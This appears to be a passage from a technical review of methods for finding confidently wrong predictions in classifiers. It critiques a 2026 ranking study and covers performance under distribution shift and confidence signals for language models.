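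Capture also counts all errors equally, which matters when some do more harm than others. Suppose the 225 high-confidence errors consist of 25 missed tumours and 200 false alarms, and a missed tumour does 20 times the harm of a false alarm. One detector catches 150 false alarms and no missed tumours, and another catches 40 false alarms and 20 missed tumours. The first catches 67% of the errors and the second catches 27%. Weighted by harm, the errors total 25 × 20 + 200 = 700, so the first detector catches 150/700, or 21%, and the second catches 440/700, or 63%. AUGRC allows the same kind of weighting because its definition works with any measure of loss.

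Maurer and Bennette instead weight each error by ln(1 / (1 − confidence)), which is 2.3 at 0.90 and 4.6 at 0.99. The weight is the logarithm of the number of predictions someone would expect to check at that confidence before finding an error, which is 10 at 0.90 and 100 at 0.99. It measures how rare an error is, but not necessarily how much harm it does.

Someone should also recheck the labels of the 225 supposed errors, which is little work compared with training and testing the detectors. If 0.5% of the test labels were wrong, about 35 of the 7,000 confident predictions would be correct but counted as errors.

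### Sampling error

Capture is a proportion, and its precision depends on the number of high-confidence errors rather than the number of test cases. If a detector catches a share c of m errors, and each is caught or missed independently, then

standard error of capture = √(c(1 − c) / m)

For c = 0.7 and m = 100, the standard error is 0.046, so the 95% margin is about 9 percentage points either way. For c = 0.5 and m = 10, the margin is about 31 points, which is too wide for choosing between two reasonable detectors.

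Capture is more uncertain when errors cluster in input space, because a detector tends to catch or miss similar errors together. In the extreme case, 100 errors might form ten groups of ten, and the detector would catch or miss each group as a whole. A capture of 0.7 would then have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points instead of 9. An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole groups, such as all the scans from one patient or machine, instead of single predictions.

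When two detectors are tested on the same errors, the difference between their captures can be estimated more precisely than either capture alone. Suppose one detector catches 70 of 100 errors and the other catches 60. If the first catches 20 that the second misses, and the second catches 10 that the first misses, the difference is 10 points with a margin of about 11, so it could be chance. If those numbers are 11 and 1, the difference is still 10 points, but the margin is only about 6.5. Evaluators should therefore publish how many errors each detector caught that the other missed, as well as the two captures.

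## What did a direct comparison of the three approaches find?

In a July 2026 preprint, Cenacchi and colleagues compared how well raw confidence, recalibration, trust scores and their own new ranking method find high-confidence errors. On three of the seven datasets, reviewing 20% of cases caught about 70% of these errors with the new method and less than 3% with raw confidence. Most of that gap seems to come from the order in which cases are reviewed, and little from new information about the inputs.

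All seven datasets are tables with two classes. In Adult, the classifier predicts from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and in Bank Marketing it predicts whether a customer will open a deposit account. Spambase contains emails, Nomao contains pairs of records that may describe the same place, and Phoneme contains speech sounds that are either nasal or oral. MiniBooNE and Magic Telescope come from physics, and the classifier separates the particles of interest from background events.

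For each dataset, the researchers trained seven kinds of classifier and kept the one that predicted classes with the highest AUROC in five-fold cross-validation. They ran everything four times with different random seeds. The main results use a confidence threshold of 0.90 and a review budget of 20%.

The baseline on each dataset was whichever of six candidates did best on validation data: raw confidence, temperature scaling, Platt scaling, isotonic regression, beta calibration or the trust score. It was fixed before the test.

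### The new rankers

Cenacchi and colleagues base their new method on the hypothesis that confident errors cluster where the classifier is very certain but similar training examples give it little support, or where a small change to the input would shift the prediction. For each prediction, they compute ten signals in three groups.

The certainty signals are raw confidence, the gap between the two class probabilities, and entropy.

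The support signals describe how the input relates to the training data. One is based on the input's distance from the average training example. The paper calls it local support, although the average is taken over the whole training set. It equals 1 for any input closer to that average than the median training example is, and falls to 0 at the 95th percentile of training distances. Another signal, agreement, is the share of the nearest training examples that belong to their most common class. If nine of a scan's ten neighbours are healthy, agreement is 0.9. The formula ignores the predicted class, so a "no cancer" prediction surrounded by ten tumour scans has an agreement of 1, although its trust score would probably be low.

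The stability signals come from mixing the input x with nearby training examples:

x′ = (1 − λ)x + λ × neighbour, with λ = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3

They record the average and largest change in p, how much its log-odds vary, and how often the predicted class stays the same. If a scan's probability of cancer changes from 0.03 to 0.05, 0.06 and 0.10, the average change is 0.04 and the predicted class stays the same each time.

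The main ranker is a logistic regression on all ten signals, fitted on validation data. Its target is 1 for a high-confidence error and 0 for everything else, including low-confidence errors. The training loss gives high-confidence errors extra weight, but this mostly raises all the scores together, so it should barely affect the ranking.

Two other rankers use fixed weights and no training. One looks only at stability:

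stability score = 0.7 × average change in p + 0.3 × share of altered copies whose predicted class changes

The other adds up signals from all three groups, with the largest weight on raw confidence. The paper compares the best of the three rankers on each dataset with the best baseline.

### Results on the seven datasets

The table gives capture with a 20% budget, averaged over the four runs.

| Dataset | Raw confidence | Selected baseline | Best of the new family |
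|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.025 | 0.108 (trust score) | 0.728 (learned) |
| Bank Marketing | 0.007 | 0.212 (trust score) | 0.740 (learned) |
| MiniBooNE | 0.008 | 0.314 (trust score) | 0.669 (learned) |
| Magic Telescope | 0.068 | 0.075 (beta calibration) | 0.221 (learned) |
| Nomao | 0.000 | 0.654 (trust score) | 0.728 (stability) |
| Spambase | 0.019 | 0.468 (trust score) | 0.437 (stability) |
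| Phoneme | 0.083 | 0.511 (isotonic regression) | 0.333 (learned) |

On Adult, the classifier made 117 high-confidence errors per run. The trust score found about 11 of them and the new ranker about 84. The new ranker's advantage on the first three datasets was also large at confidence thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95, and with each of three tree-based classifiers.

The baseline captured more errors than the stability score on Spambase and Phoneme. On Spambase, however, the stability score had the better AUROC for high-confidence errors (0.762 against 0.691).

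Of the three approaches, trust scores did best on five of the seven datasets, and a calibrator did best on the other two, Magic and Phoneme. On Nomao and Spambase, trust scores captured far more high-confidence errors than chance. But on both Adult and Magic, the selected baseline captured less than the 0.20 expected of a random review. On Adult, 95% of random reviews captured between 0.13 and 0.27, so the trust score's 0.108 is too low to be bad luck, and its ranking must have led reviewers away from the high-confidence errors.

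### Why the baselines fell below chance

Trust scores are low for inputs near the boundary between classes. The classifier's confidence is usually low for these inputs too, so a reviewer who starts with the lowest trust scores probably uses much of the review budget on predictions with confidence below 0.90, which can't count as high-confidence errors. This would explain the result on Adult even if trust scores rank the confident predictions well.

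A different problem is that the raw-confidence baseline apparently puts the most confident predictions first for review. Cenacchi and colleagues put the highest scores first for every ranker and describe this baseline as sorting directly by confidence. The 0.025 on Adult fits this reading, because reviewing the least confident predictions first would have captured no high-confidence errors if more than a fifth of the predictions had confidence below 0.90. The paper does not test threshold-first ranking.

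Recalibration could do little to improve a review that starts with the most confident predictions. Platt scaling captured 0.022 on Adult and 0.008 on both Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE, almost the same as raw confidence. Its ECE on these datasets was between 0.004 and 0.011, so the probabilities were accurate on average. Isotonic regression on Phoneme was a surprising exception. It captured 0.511, compared with 0.083 for raw confidence. With so few errors, a few ties or changes in rank can make a large difference.

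Cenacchi and colleagues also tested a learned failure predictor, which had capture scores of 0.000 on Adult, 0.063 on Bank Marketing and 0.249 on MiniBooNE. Failure predictors are usually trained to find errors of any kind, and most errors have low confidence. If this one was trained the same way, it was trained for a task that the capture score does not measure. The new ranker had an advantage because it was trained on exactly the errors that the test counted.

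### How much comes from confidence alone?

The paper's ablation helps separate the effect of this training from the effect of the new signals. Cenacchi and colleagues took the three datasets where the learned ranker had done best and refitted it without some of the signals.

| Signals available | Average capture | Adult | Bank Marketing | MiniBooNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.723 | 0.744 | 0.750 | 0.676 |
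| Certainty only | 0.797 | 0.780 | 0.822 | 0.788 |
| Stability only | 0.286 | 0.192 | 0.326 | 0.341 |
| Support only | 0.332 | 0.272 | 0.360 | 0.364 |
| All except certainty | 0.368 | 0.303 | 0.419 | 0.383 |
| All except stability | 0.784 | 0.743 | 0.827 | 0.782 |
| All except support | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.698 |

The ranker did best on average with only the certainty signals, and all of these are functions of a single probability. Write s for raw confidence. The gap between the class probabilities is 2s − 1, and entropy is H(s) = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s). A logistic regression on the three signals therefore reduces to

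score = A × s + B × H(s) + C

The slope of this curve is A − B ln(s / (1 − s)). If A and B are positive, the score rises with confidence until ln(s / (1 − s)) equals A/B, and then falls. For example, with A = 3, B = 1 and C = 0, the score peaks at a confidence of about 0.95.

| Raw confidence | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2.19 | 2.97 | 3.03 | 3.05 | 3.03 |

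A reviewer who follows this score checks predictions with confidence near 0.95 first and reaches those at 0.90 and 0.99 before any at 0.85 or below. The peak's location depends on the values of A and B, which the paper does not list. But training on high-confidence errors favors a peak near the 0.90 threshold, since errors below it don't count and errors far above it are rare.

Threshold-first ranking achieves the same thing without training. If the error rate falls steadily as confidence rises above 0.90, this ranking should have captured at least as much as the certainty-only ranker, which captured about 0.80 on these three datasets. That would beat the full method, but confirming it would require running the comparison.

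The next table separates the effect of training from the effect of the signals.

| Ranking | Trained on high-confidence errors? | Average capture on the same three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Raw confidence | No | 0.01 |
| Learned ranker, certainty signals only | Yes | 0.80 |
| Fixed weights, signals from all three groups | No | 0.27 |
| Learned ranker, all ten signals | Yes | 0.72 |

Capture rises by almost 0.80 from the first row to the second, although both use the same information about each input. The whole increase must therefore come from the new target and the labelled examples. Adding the other seven signals then lowers capture by 0.07.

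The ablation gives no sign that support and stability helped to find errors on these datasets, but it doesn't prove that they did harm. On Adult, the difference between 0.780 and 0.744 is within the uncertainty of the main results, and the ablation has no intervals of its own. On MiniBooNE the difference is larger, 0.788 against 0.676. Fitting ten weights to a limited number of errors may have added noise, or the regression may have improved log loss in a way that reduced capture.

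The fixed-weight score was meant to guard against this problem. Cenacchi and colleagues argue that if a simple formula can find the concentrated errors, the pattern can't be an artefact of training. But on Adult, the formula captured 0.188, slightly less than a random review. It did better on Bank Marketing (0.289) and MiniBooNE (0.331), but still captured less than half as much as the trained ranker.

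Without certainty signals, the trained ranker captured 0.368, above the 0.211 that trust scores averaged on the same datasets. Some of this may still be information about confidence. For a small change δ in the log-odds, p changes by approximately

p(1 − p) × δ

At p = 0.90 the factor is 0.09, and at p = 0.99 it is 0.0099, so the same change in log-odds moves p nine times as far at 0.90 as at 0.99. The size of the change in p therefore gives a ranker some information about how confident the original prediction was.

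### Are the errors poorly supported or unstable?

The hypothesis makes a prediction that doesn't depend on any ranker. Among confident predictions, those with weak support or high instability should contain more errors than the rest. Cenacchi and colleagues define the difference as

gap = P(high-confidence error | confident, weakly supported and unstable) − P(high-confidence error | confident)

The paper's tables don't give a value for this gap, but they describe regions found by clustering predictions with similar signals. The table shows the region with the most high-confidence errors in each dataset.

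| Dataset | Share of high-confidence errors | Average support | Average instability | Predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 74% | 0.950 | 0.008 | 96.8% |
| Bank Marketing | 67% | 0.943 | 0.007 | 98.0% |
| MiniBooNE | 41% | 0.926 | 0.022 | 95.5% |
| Magic Telescope | 67% | 0.947 | 0.011 | 95.1% |
| Nomao | 43% | 0.871 | 0.019 | 96.3% |
| Spambase | 53% | 0.947 | 0.025 | 96.2% |
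| Phoneme | 67% | 0.789 | 0.020 | 86.9% |

On the three strongest datasets, support averaged 0.94 and instability 0.012. If instability is the average change in the probability p, mixing inputs with their neighbours changed p by only about one percentage point. The main regions were therefore well supported and stable, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

Nearly all the predictions in these regions were right, so the averages can't show whether the few errors had lower support or higher instability than the correct predictions around them. Answering that would require a comparison of errors and correct predictions at the same raw confidence.

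The first column is also weaker evidence of concentration than it appears. A region with 74% of the high-confidence errors is remarkable if it contains 10% of the confident predictions, but not if it contains 74% of them, and the paper does not report the regions' sizes. Adult's region must be fairly large, because it held about 86 of the 117 errors and only 3.2% of its predictions were wrong, which implies at least about 2,700 predictions. A perfectly calibrated model would also have a 3.2% error rate on predictions with an average confidence of 0.968.

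The clustering also depended on information about errors, because its inputs included the output of the learned ranker, which was trained on high-confidence errors from the validation data. That training would cause some high-confidence errors in the test data to group together even if support and stability were useless.

Kalita and Singh (2026) found in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that confident errors can persist when an image changes slightly. They altered images in six mild ways, such as rotating them by two degrees or blurring them slightly, and counted how often the predicted class stayed the same. On retinal scans, one network kept its prediction for 91% of the altered copies but was right on only 63% of the scans, partly because the training and test data contained the diseases in different proportions.

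They also explain why stability may repeat what confidence already shows. Before another class can overtake the predicted one, the largest logit has to fall and a rival has to rise by a combined amount at least equal to the lead between them. It follows that

if the predicted class changes, lead ≤ √2 × size of the change in the logits

The original prediction already gives the lead, so stability can add information only if wrong predictions move further than right ones that start from the same logits. Kalita and Singh found that, at a fixed lead, the size of the movement separated errors from correct predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

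The most relevant test used only predictions with confidence of at least 0.90, which left about 600 images per run, including 15 errors. Stability had an AUROC of 0.508, while the lead reached 0.773. Adding stability to a logistic regression on confidence and lead changed the AUROC by 0.001. With only 15 errors, any single run is unreliable, but the full analysis of all errors showed the same pattern across many networks.

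This isn't a direct test of the tabular rankers, because Cenacchi and colleagues mixed each input with real training examples. That mixing might reveal a nearby group from another class that a slight rotation would not.

A small workshop paper, *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026), found something similar in language models. Okutomi added noise to the inputs of three models and measured how far their internal states moved. On average, the states did not move clearly farther for 40 questions that a fourth model had answered confidently but wrongly than for 40 it had answered confidently and correctly. The test is indirect because the answers came from that fourth model, not the three being tested.

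### The authors' reply

Cenacchi and colleagues argue that certainty shows where confident errors begin to appear on Adult, Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE, and that support and stability help to locate the errors, explain them and apply the method to other datasets. They therefore reject the conclusion that their ablation shows only certainty matters. They also distinguish sorting by raw confidence from using a ranker that learns from certainty signals, since only the ranker worked.

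The learned certainty ranker worked because it put confident predictions in a better order for review. It did this without information about neighbours or stability, which suggests that errors on these three datasets clustered at confidence levels near the threshold more than in particular regions of input space.

The results on Nomao and Spambase are better evidence for the paper's claim. The stability score captured 0.728 on Nomao and 0.437 on Spambase, while the learned ranker captured 0.561 and 0.279. The stability score has fixed weights, so training on high-confidence errors can't explain its success.

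The size of the review budget might explain why capture of high-confidence errors differs between datasets. Suppose only 1,000 of 10,000 predictions have confidence below 0.90. A reviewer who checks the 2,000 least certain predictions would cover all of these and the 1,000 just above the threshold. Any score that roughly ranks predictions by uncertainty would then find many high-confidence errors. The learned failure predictor fits this explanation, with a capture of 0.573 on Nomao and 0.410 on Spambase but zero on Adult. The paper gives no certainty-only result for Nomao or Spambase, so we can't tell whether stability adds anything on those datasets.

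The advantage over the trust score is also uncertain. On Nomao, the bootstrap estimate of the gain was 0.092, but the 95% interval included zero (−0.047 to 0.234). On Spambase, the trust score captured more errors.

For Magic Telescope, Cenacchi and colleagues separately suggest that strong classifiers may already have learned the local structure that the new signals describe. A neural network called SAINT reached a capture of 0.537 there, more than double the new family's 0.221. But the two captures could differ even if neither classifier had learned anything about local structure, because different classifiers make different high-confidence errors and may give more or fewer predictions a confidence of 0.90.

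### How reliable are the numbers?

The gains on Adult, Bank Marketing and MiniBooNE are much too large to be due to chance. Their bootstrap intervals all lie between 0.28 and 0.76, and in 10,000 simulations random review never did as well as the new family. The remaining doubt about these gains concerns the baselines.

On Magic, the new family's score of 0.221 is hardly different from that of random review. About 32% of random reviews would have done at least as well (p = 0.317). The comparison also favors the new method, because its ranker could learn to skip predictions below 0.90 and the random reviewer could not.

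Phoneme had too few high-confidence errors for a firm result, so Cenacchi and colleagues reasonably treat it as a boundary case and do not count it against their hypothesis. The number of errors is unclear. Random reviews captured between 9% and 33% of them, which fits about 33 errors per run. But the bootstrap interval for the new family's gain runs from −0.667 to 0.333, which would be more typical of only a few errors. Another table gives a much narrower interval for the family's capture, from 0.264 to 0.402. All these intervals come from only four runs per dataset.

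Several other figures differ between tables.

| Quantity | Values reported |
|---|---|
| Capture by the learned ranker on Adult | 0.718, 0.728, 0.744 |
| Capture by the learned ranker on Magic | 0.221, 0.243, 0.345 |
| Gain over the best baseline on Adult | 0.621, 0.675 |
| Gain over the best baseline on Phoneme | −0.178, −0.006 |

The differences on Adult don't affect the conclusion, but those on Magic could. A capture of 0.345 would be above the range containing 95% of random reviews, which ends at 0.316, while 0.221 is well inside it. The paper doesn't explain the differences, which might come from separate runs.

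The settings of the stability signals also affected the gain. On MiniBooNE, it fell from 0.417 to 0.172 when the neighbour's share of the mixture was cut from 0.30 to 0.05. The average gain on the three strongest datasets rose from 0.362 with five neighbours to 0.495 with 20. These changes don't reverse the result, but a user would have to choose the settings carefully.

The reported benefit of weighted Platt scaling also looks doubtful. Cenacchi and colleagues used their signals to weight examples when fitting Platt scaling, with extra emphasis on known high-confidence errors, and report that this cut the Brier score on Adult from 0.086 to 0.065. Platt scaling with a positive slope can lower the Brier score only by reducing calibration error. The unweighted version had an ECE of just 0.006, so removing its remaining calibration error should have lowered the Brier score by far less than the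 reported 0.021.

The reported log loss is odd for a similar reason. Ordinary Platt scaling already minimises log loss on the data used to fit it, so changing the weights should raise log loss slightly on similar data. Instead, it fell from 0.273 to 0.220. A difference in how the two versions were scored seems more likely than a real improvement of that size. In any case, the weighting hardly helped reviewers find errors on Adult, where capture went from 0.022 to 0.024.

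The comparison appears to have no independent replication or published reply as of October 2026. *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates* (2026) uses a similar capture measure and reports 88.9% with a 20% budget, compared with 32% to 37% for general confidence and energy scores. But its targets are confident predictions that break down when some of the evidence fails, and these can be correct on the original input. The result therefore can't confirm or refute the findings on high-confidence errors.

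A replication could start from the code and stored predictions that Cenacchi and colleagues released for reviewers. The most useful addition would be to test threshold-first ranking, trust scores and the learned ranker on the confident predictions alone. This would show whether trust scores flag confident errors that raw confidence misses.

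## Do the findings hold for shifted data and language models?

Cenacchi and colleagues tested every ranking on cases from the same tables as the validation data. A hospital's cases may stop resembling its validation data if it buys a new scanner, starts to see sicker patients or encounters a disease that is missing from the training set. Each of these changes causes a distribution shift, a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data its engineers used to build and check it. Language models raise a separate problem because they write free text, so there is often no fixed list of classes from which to take the largest probability.

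### How a shift breaks each method

A fitted calibrator can become wrong when the mix of patients changes. Suppose 5% of the validation patients had cancer, and the hospital then takes over a referral clinic where 20% do. If tumour scans and healthy scans each look the same as before, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds of cancer = old odds × (0.20 / 0.80) / (0.05 / 0.95) = old odds × 4.75

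At the old hospital, a calibrated "no cancer" prediction at 0.97 means a 3% chance of cancer. At the clinic the chance is 13%, so these predictions are right only 87% of the time. A hospital that knows the new cancer rate can apply this formula without labelling any scans. The correction doesn't change how the "no cancer" predictions rank by confidence.

Changes in the images are harder to correct. If a new scanner blurs small tumours, no general formula links the old confidences to the new error rates, so the engineers need labelled scans from that scanner to refit the calibrator.

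Even a threshold with a statistical guarantee can fail in the same way. Gogulapati counted the errors above each candidate threshold on a calibration set and calculated an upper limit on the true error rate. He made the limits strict enough to hold with 95% confidence for all 315 rules he considered. With raw confidence, his chosen threshold accepted 845 of 1,000 calibration images. The model misclassified 15 of those, an error rate of 1.8%, and the upper limit was 4.0%, below his target of 5%. The same threshold accepted 85% of 10,000 test images, and the model misclassified 2.1% of those.

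The guarantee assumes that future images come from the same population as the calibration images, and Gogulapati tested only unshifted data. If a new camera raised the true error rate to 10%, the calculated limit would still be 4.0%. Recalculating the limit requires new labels, which are scarce just after a change of equipment. When Gogulapati used 250 calibration images instead of 1,000, thresholds on raw confidence could accept only 71% of the test images under the same target, and no threshold on his distance score met the target.

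A failure predictor depends on old errors even more directly. If most validation errors were on blurred scans, it learns to flag blurred scans, which doesn't help when a new scanner takes sharp images from an unfamiliar angle. Lee's database agent had a similar problem with questions it should have declined.

Distance-based scores need no examples of the new errors, so they may detect a shift that a failure predictor misses. But they respond only to changes that move inputs in the feature space. A scan unlike anything in the training set is far from every class, which its distance to the nearest training scan would show, but its trust score might not because it is a ratio of distances. A higher cancer rate changes no individual scan, so no distance can reveal it. And if the network's features barely distinguish blurred scans from sharp ones, a blurred tumour scan can land among healthy ones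 and get a high trust score.

### Tests on shifted data

Rabanser and Papernot tested selective prediction on two kinds of shifted image. CIFAR-10C consists of the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 types of damage, such as noise, fog and blur, at increasing severity. In Camelyon17, the classifier looks for cancer in tissue slides from a hospital that supplied none of the training slides. As the shift grew, accuracy on the answered cases fell further below what a perfect ordering would achieve, and Rabanser and Papernot conclude that the classifiers became confidently wrong. They published these results only as curves, which reflect accuracy as well as ranking and so can't show how much worse the ranking became.

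They recommend statistical tests that compare the features of new inputs with those of the training data to detect the shift. They also suggest giving more weight to the old examples that most resemble the new data, which can only work if such examples exist.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) measured how shifts in satellite images affect classifiers. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of features. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. The table shows average accuracy across all the encoders and four datasets.

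| Damage | None | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Cloud | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Confidence did not fall nearly as fast. The average ECE was below 0.04 on clean images, but under the heaviest cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the encoder, and almost every model was overconfident. Neither temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images nor an ensemble of five classifiers corrected this. A Gaussian process classifier, which has a built-in estimate of its own uncertainty, roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

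Lehmann and colleagues conclude that abstaining on low confidence cannot prevent errors that the model makes confidently. But their most severe conditions are a harsh test of abstention. Accuracy there is 15%, so even if the model abstained on 10% of the cases and all of those were errors, it would be right on only 17% (0.15/0.90) of the rest. Cloud also covers the whole image at that severity, so a person might not recognise the scene either. The important failure is that the model's confidence stayed high when the cloud hid the scene.

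The results also suggest that calibration on clean validation data is a poor guide for choosing a model to use on cloudy images. Lehmann and colleagues ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under moderate cloud, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.07.

Distance scores may miss a shift when they are built on certain features. Lehmann and colleagues compared how each encoder arranged the images in feature space before and after damage, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. Encoders pretrained on satellite images scored about 0.82 and those pretrained on everyday photographs about 0.61, although both lost a similar amount of information about the classes. A distance score built on the satellite-pretrained features might detect little change. This is only an inference, because the measure describes the overall arrangement of the images and can stay high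 even when every image has moved.

Lehmann and colleagues also counted the images whose features had moved more than the median but that the classifier still got wrong with confidence above 0.90. These made up about 14% of test images for the satellite encoders and 6% for the others. Movement might therefore expose some high-confidence errors, but they measured it by comparing each damaged image with its clean original, which a system in use doesn't have.

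In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) directly compared raw confidence with the largest logit's lead over the second largest and with the distance to the nearest training examples. This distance ignores classes, so it is not a trust score. The table gives selective risk for an ImageNet classifier with 89% accuracy, averaged over all coverages and, separately, over coverages up to 10%, which include only its most trusted predictions.

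| Test images | Coverages averaged | Raw confidence | Logit lead | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 3.4% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Ordinary and damaged | All | 5.9% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Ordinary and new classes | All | 12.6% | 11.7% | 10.8% |
| Ordinary | Up to 10% | 3.2% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Ordinary and damaged | Up to 10% | 4.5% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Ordinary and new classes | Up to 10% | 13.1% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

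Over all coverages, distance beat raw confidence only when the test included objects from classes the network had never seen. Among the most trusted predictions, distance did better in every condition because raw confidence did so badly there. Even on ordinary images, the predictions with the highest raw confidence had almost the same risk as the average prediction. The logit lead corrected most of this weakness without any training data. It ranks predictions in the same order as temperature scaling at a temperature close to zero, so changing the temperature could have removed many errors from the top of this network's ranking.

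The advantage did not carry over to natural shifts. Liang and colleagues also tested wildlife photographs, including some from cameras at new locations, and product reviews, including some from new customers. At coverages up to 10%, raw confidence had a risk of 1.4% on the wildlife photographs and 1.9% on the reviews, while the logit lead had 1.8% on both. Distance had 8.2% and 16.1%, even with the number of neighbours that had worked best. A distance score can therefore detect unfamiliar objects but still be poor at predicting errors on familiar ones. Liang and colleagues proposed the logit lead for this purpose, so the wildlife and review results, where it gained little or nothing, are a useful check on their ImageNet result.

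### What replaces softmax confidence in language models?

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a softmax probability for each one. In a multiple-choice test, the answer can be a single token, such as the letter B, and its probability serves as raw confidence. Rabanser and Papernot used this score for Gemma 3 and found the same pattern as with images. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE but did not close the gap from a perfect ordering, while an ensemble of five fine-tuned copies reduced both.

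Confidence is harder to measure for longer answers. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so it shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.95 each give 0.95²⁰ = 0.36, even if every other answer is much less likely. The model also splits probability between different wordings of the same answer. It might give 0.4 to "pneumonia" and 0.3 to "the patient has pneumonia", so its total probability for that diagnosis is at least 0.7. *OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) distinguishes the probability of a piece of text from the probability of the decision it expresses.

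Engineers therefore use several other signals.

| Signal | What it measures | Labelled examples | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability of the words in the answer | None | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | How sure the model claims to be when asked | None | A few more words |
| Agreement | Share of repeated answers that match | None | A full run for each repeat |
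| Activation probe | Whether internal activations resemble those behind past errors | Right and wrong answers | Little, after training |
| Trust score | Distance from known right and wrong answers | A reference set | A search for neighbours |

Turning any of these into a calibrated probability also requires labelled answers. Token probabilities and probes require access to the model's outputs or internal state, which a company that rents a model over the internet may not have. A probe is a failure predictor, so it has the same weaknesses as other failure predictors.

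Stated confidence is the easiest signal to obtain when the model's probabilities are hidden. However, Tang and Chen review several studies of medical questions and report that neither stated confidence nor token probability was a good indicator of whether the answer was right. They also cite work suggesting that the later training stages that make models more helpful raise accuracy but also inflate confidence.

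A trust score works normally if the language model only sorts text into fixed classes. For free text, an engineer could treat "right" and "wrong" as the two classes and compare a new answer with earlier answers of each kind. This requires a distance measure that reflects meaning. "Give 5 mg" and "give 50 mg" differ by one character, so a measure of textual similarity might treat them as close even though one dose could be fatal. The distance must also account for the question, because the same answer can be right for one patient and wrong for another.

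### Wrong with high certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found that language models can give wrong answers with high certainty even when they have the knowledge to answer correctly. They first checked whether a model had that knowledge and then measured its certainty when it answered wrongly. The pattern was consistent across models and datasets. It challenges the assumption, made by many methods for detecting false statements by language models, that a model is uncertain when it makes them.

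*HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions that models could otherwise answer correctly. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the way of measuring certainty. The result did not depend on one choice of threshold. Certainty still tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so it was informative on average. The percentages show what share of these errors a certainty threshold would miss, but not how many confident answers someone would have to check to find an error.

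Agreement between samples fails on errors of this kind. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a question with probability r each time. If the samples are independent, then

P(all k samples give that wrong answer) = rᵏ

If each sample repeats a mistake with probability r = 0.6, all five samples repeat it only 8% of the time, so disagreement usually gives a warning. At r = 0.95, all five repeat it 77% of the time, and the wrong answer gets the highest possible agreement score. More samples don't help, because the share that match settles at r. Agreement in effect estimates the model's total probability for an answer across all its wordings, so it can't reveal when a high-probability answer is wrong.

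Five samples are also too few to rank confident answers. An answer the model gives 95% of the time and one it gives 99.9% of the time will usually both appear in all five samples, so a reviewer has no reason to check one before the other.

A separate check on the evidence may catch a mistake that a model repeats across samples. *SIEVES* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, that scores the visual evidence behind a larger model's answer about an image. This method takes one run of each model, while measuring agreement across five samples takes five runs of the larger one. The two methods can be combined by weighting each sampled answer by its evidence score. This did better than agreement alone in six of seven settings, but worse in the one that used OpenAI's o3.

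*SIEVES* also tests whether a threshold still works after a shift. The researchers chose one threshold for each method on 3,695 answers from one model and applied it unchanged to five datasets answered by o3. The scores transferred in many settings, but the researchers say this does not show that the error rate is controlled on new data. A score can still rank answers well even if the error rate at its threshold has changed.

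In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the problem to how developers train and grade models. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. If a wrong answer instead lost 9 points, Chow's rule would favour answering only when the chance of being right was above 0.90. They want developers to change the scoring of existing benchmarks along these lines so that models no longer gain from guessing. Their argument is theoretical and does not rest on measurements of particular models. It is also a weaker explanation for high token probabilities than for models answering when they should abstain, since the best available guess can still have a low probability.

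### Training a model to output decisions

OmniMed-Jev addresses the problem of wording by using a small added network to assign a probability to each answer on a list the user supplies, such as diagnoses or cell counts. Tang and Chen compared it with a text-writing model trained from the same medical model on the same images. The text model doesn't output a probability for each answer, so they reconstructed these probabilities by adding the log probabilities of the tokens in each answer and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

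| Task | ECE, text model | ECE, OmniMed-Jev |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying medical images | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Findings on chest X-rays | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Counting blood cells | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Measurements from heart and eye images | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Accuracy changed little. OmniMed-Jev's small leads on three of the tasks could be due to chance, and it was worse at counting, with an average error of 2.5 cells against 2.1. The gain is therefore in the confidence, and the comparison is between two ways of obtaining confidence from similar models. Tang and Chen acknowledge that OmniMed-Jev also had denser training signals and an extra trained component, so the output format may not explain all of the difference.

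Better calibration did not always come with better separation of right from wrong answers. Tang and Chen measured this separation as resolution, which is high when accuracy differs greatly between confidence levels. On image classification, the text model scored 0.094 and OmniMed-Jev 0.086, but 200 test cases are too few to tell which is better. A calibrator could probably have removed much of the text model's calibration error on that task without lowering its resolution.

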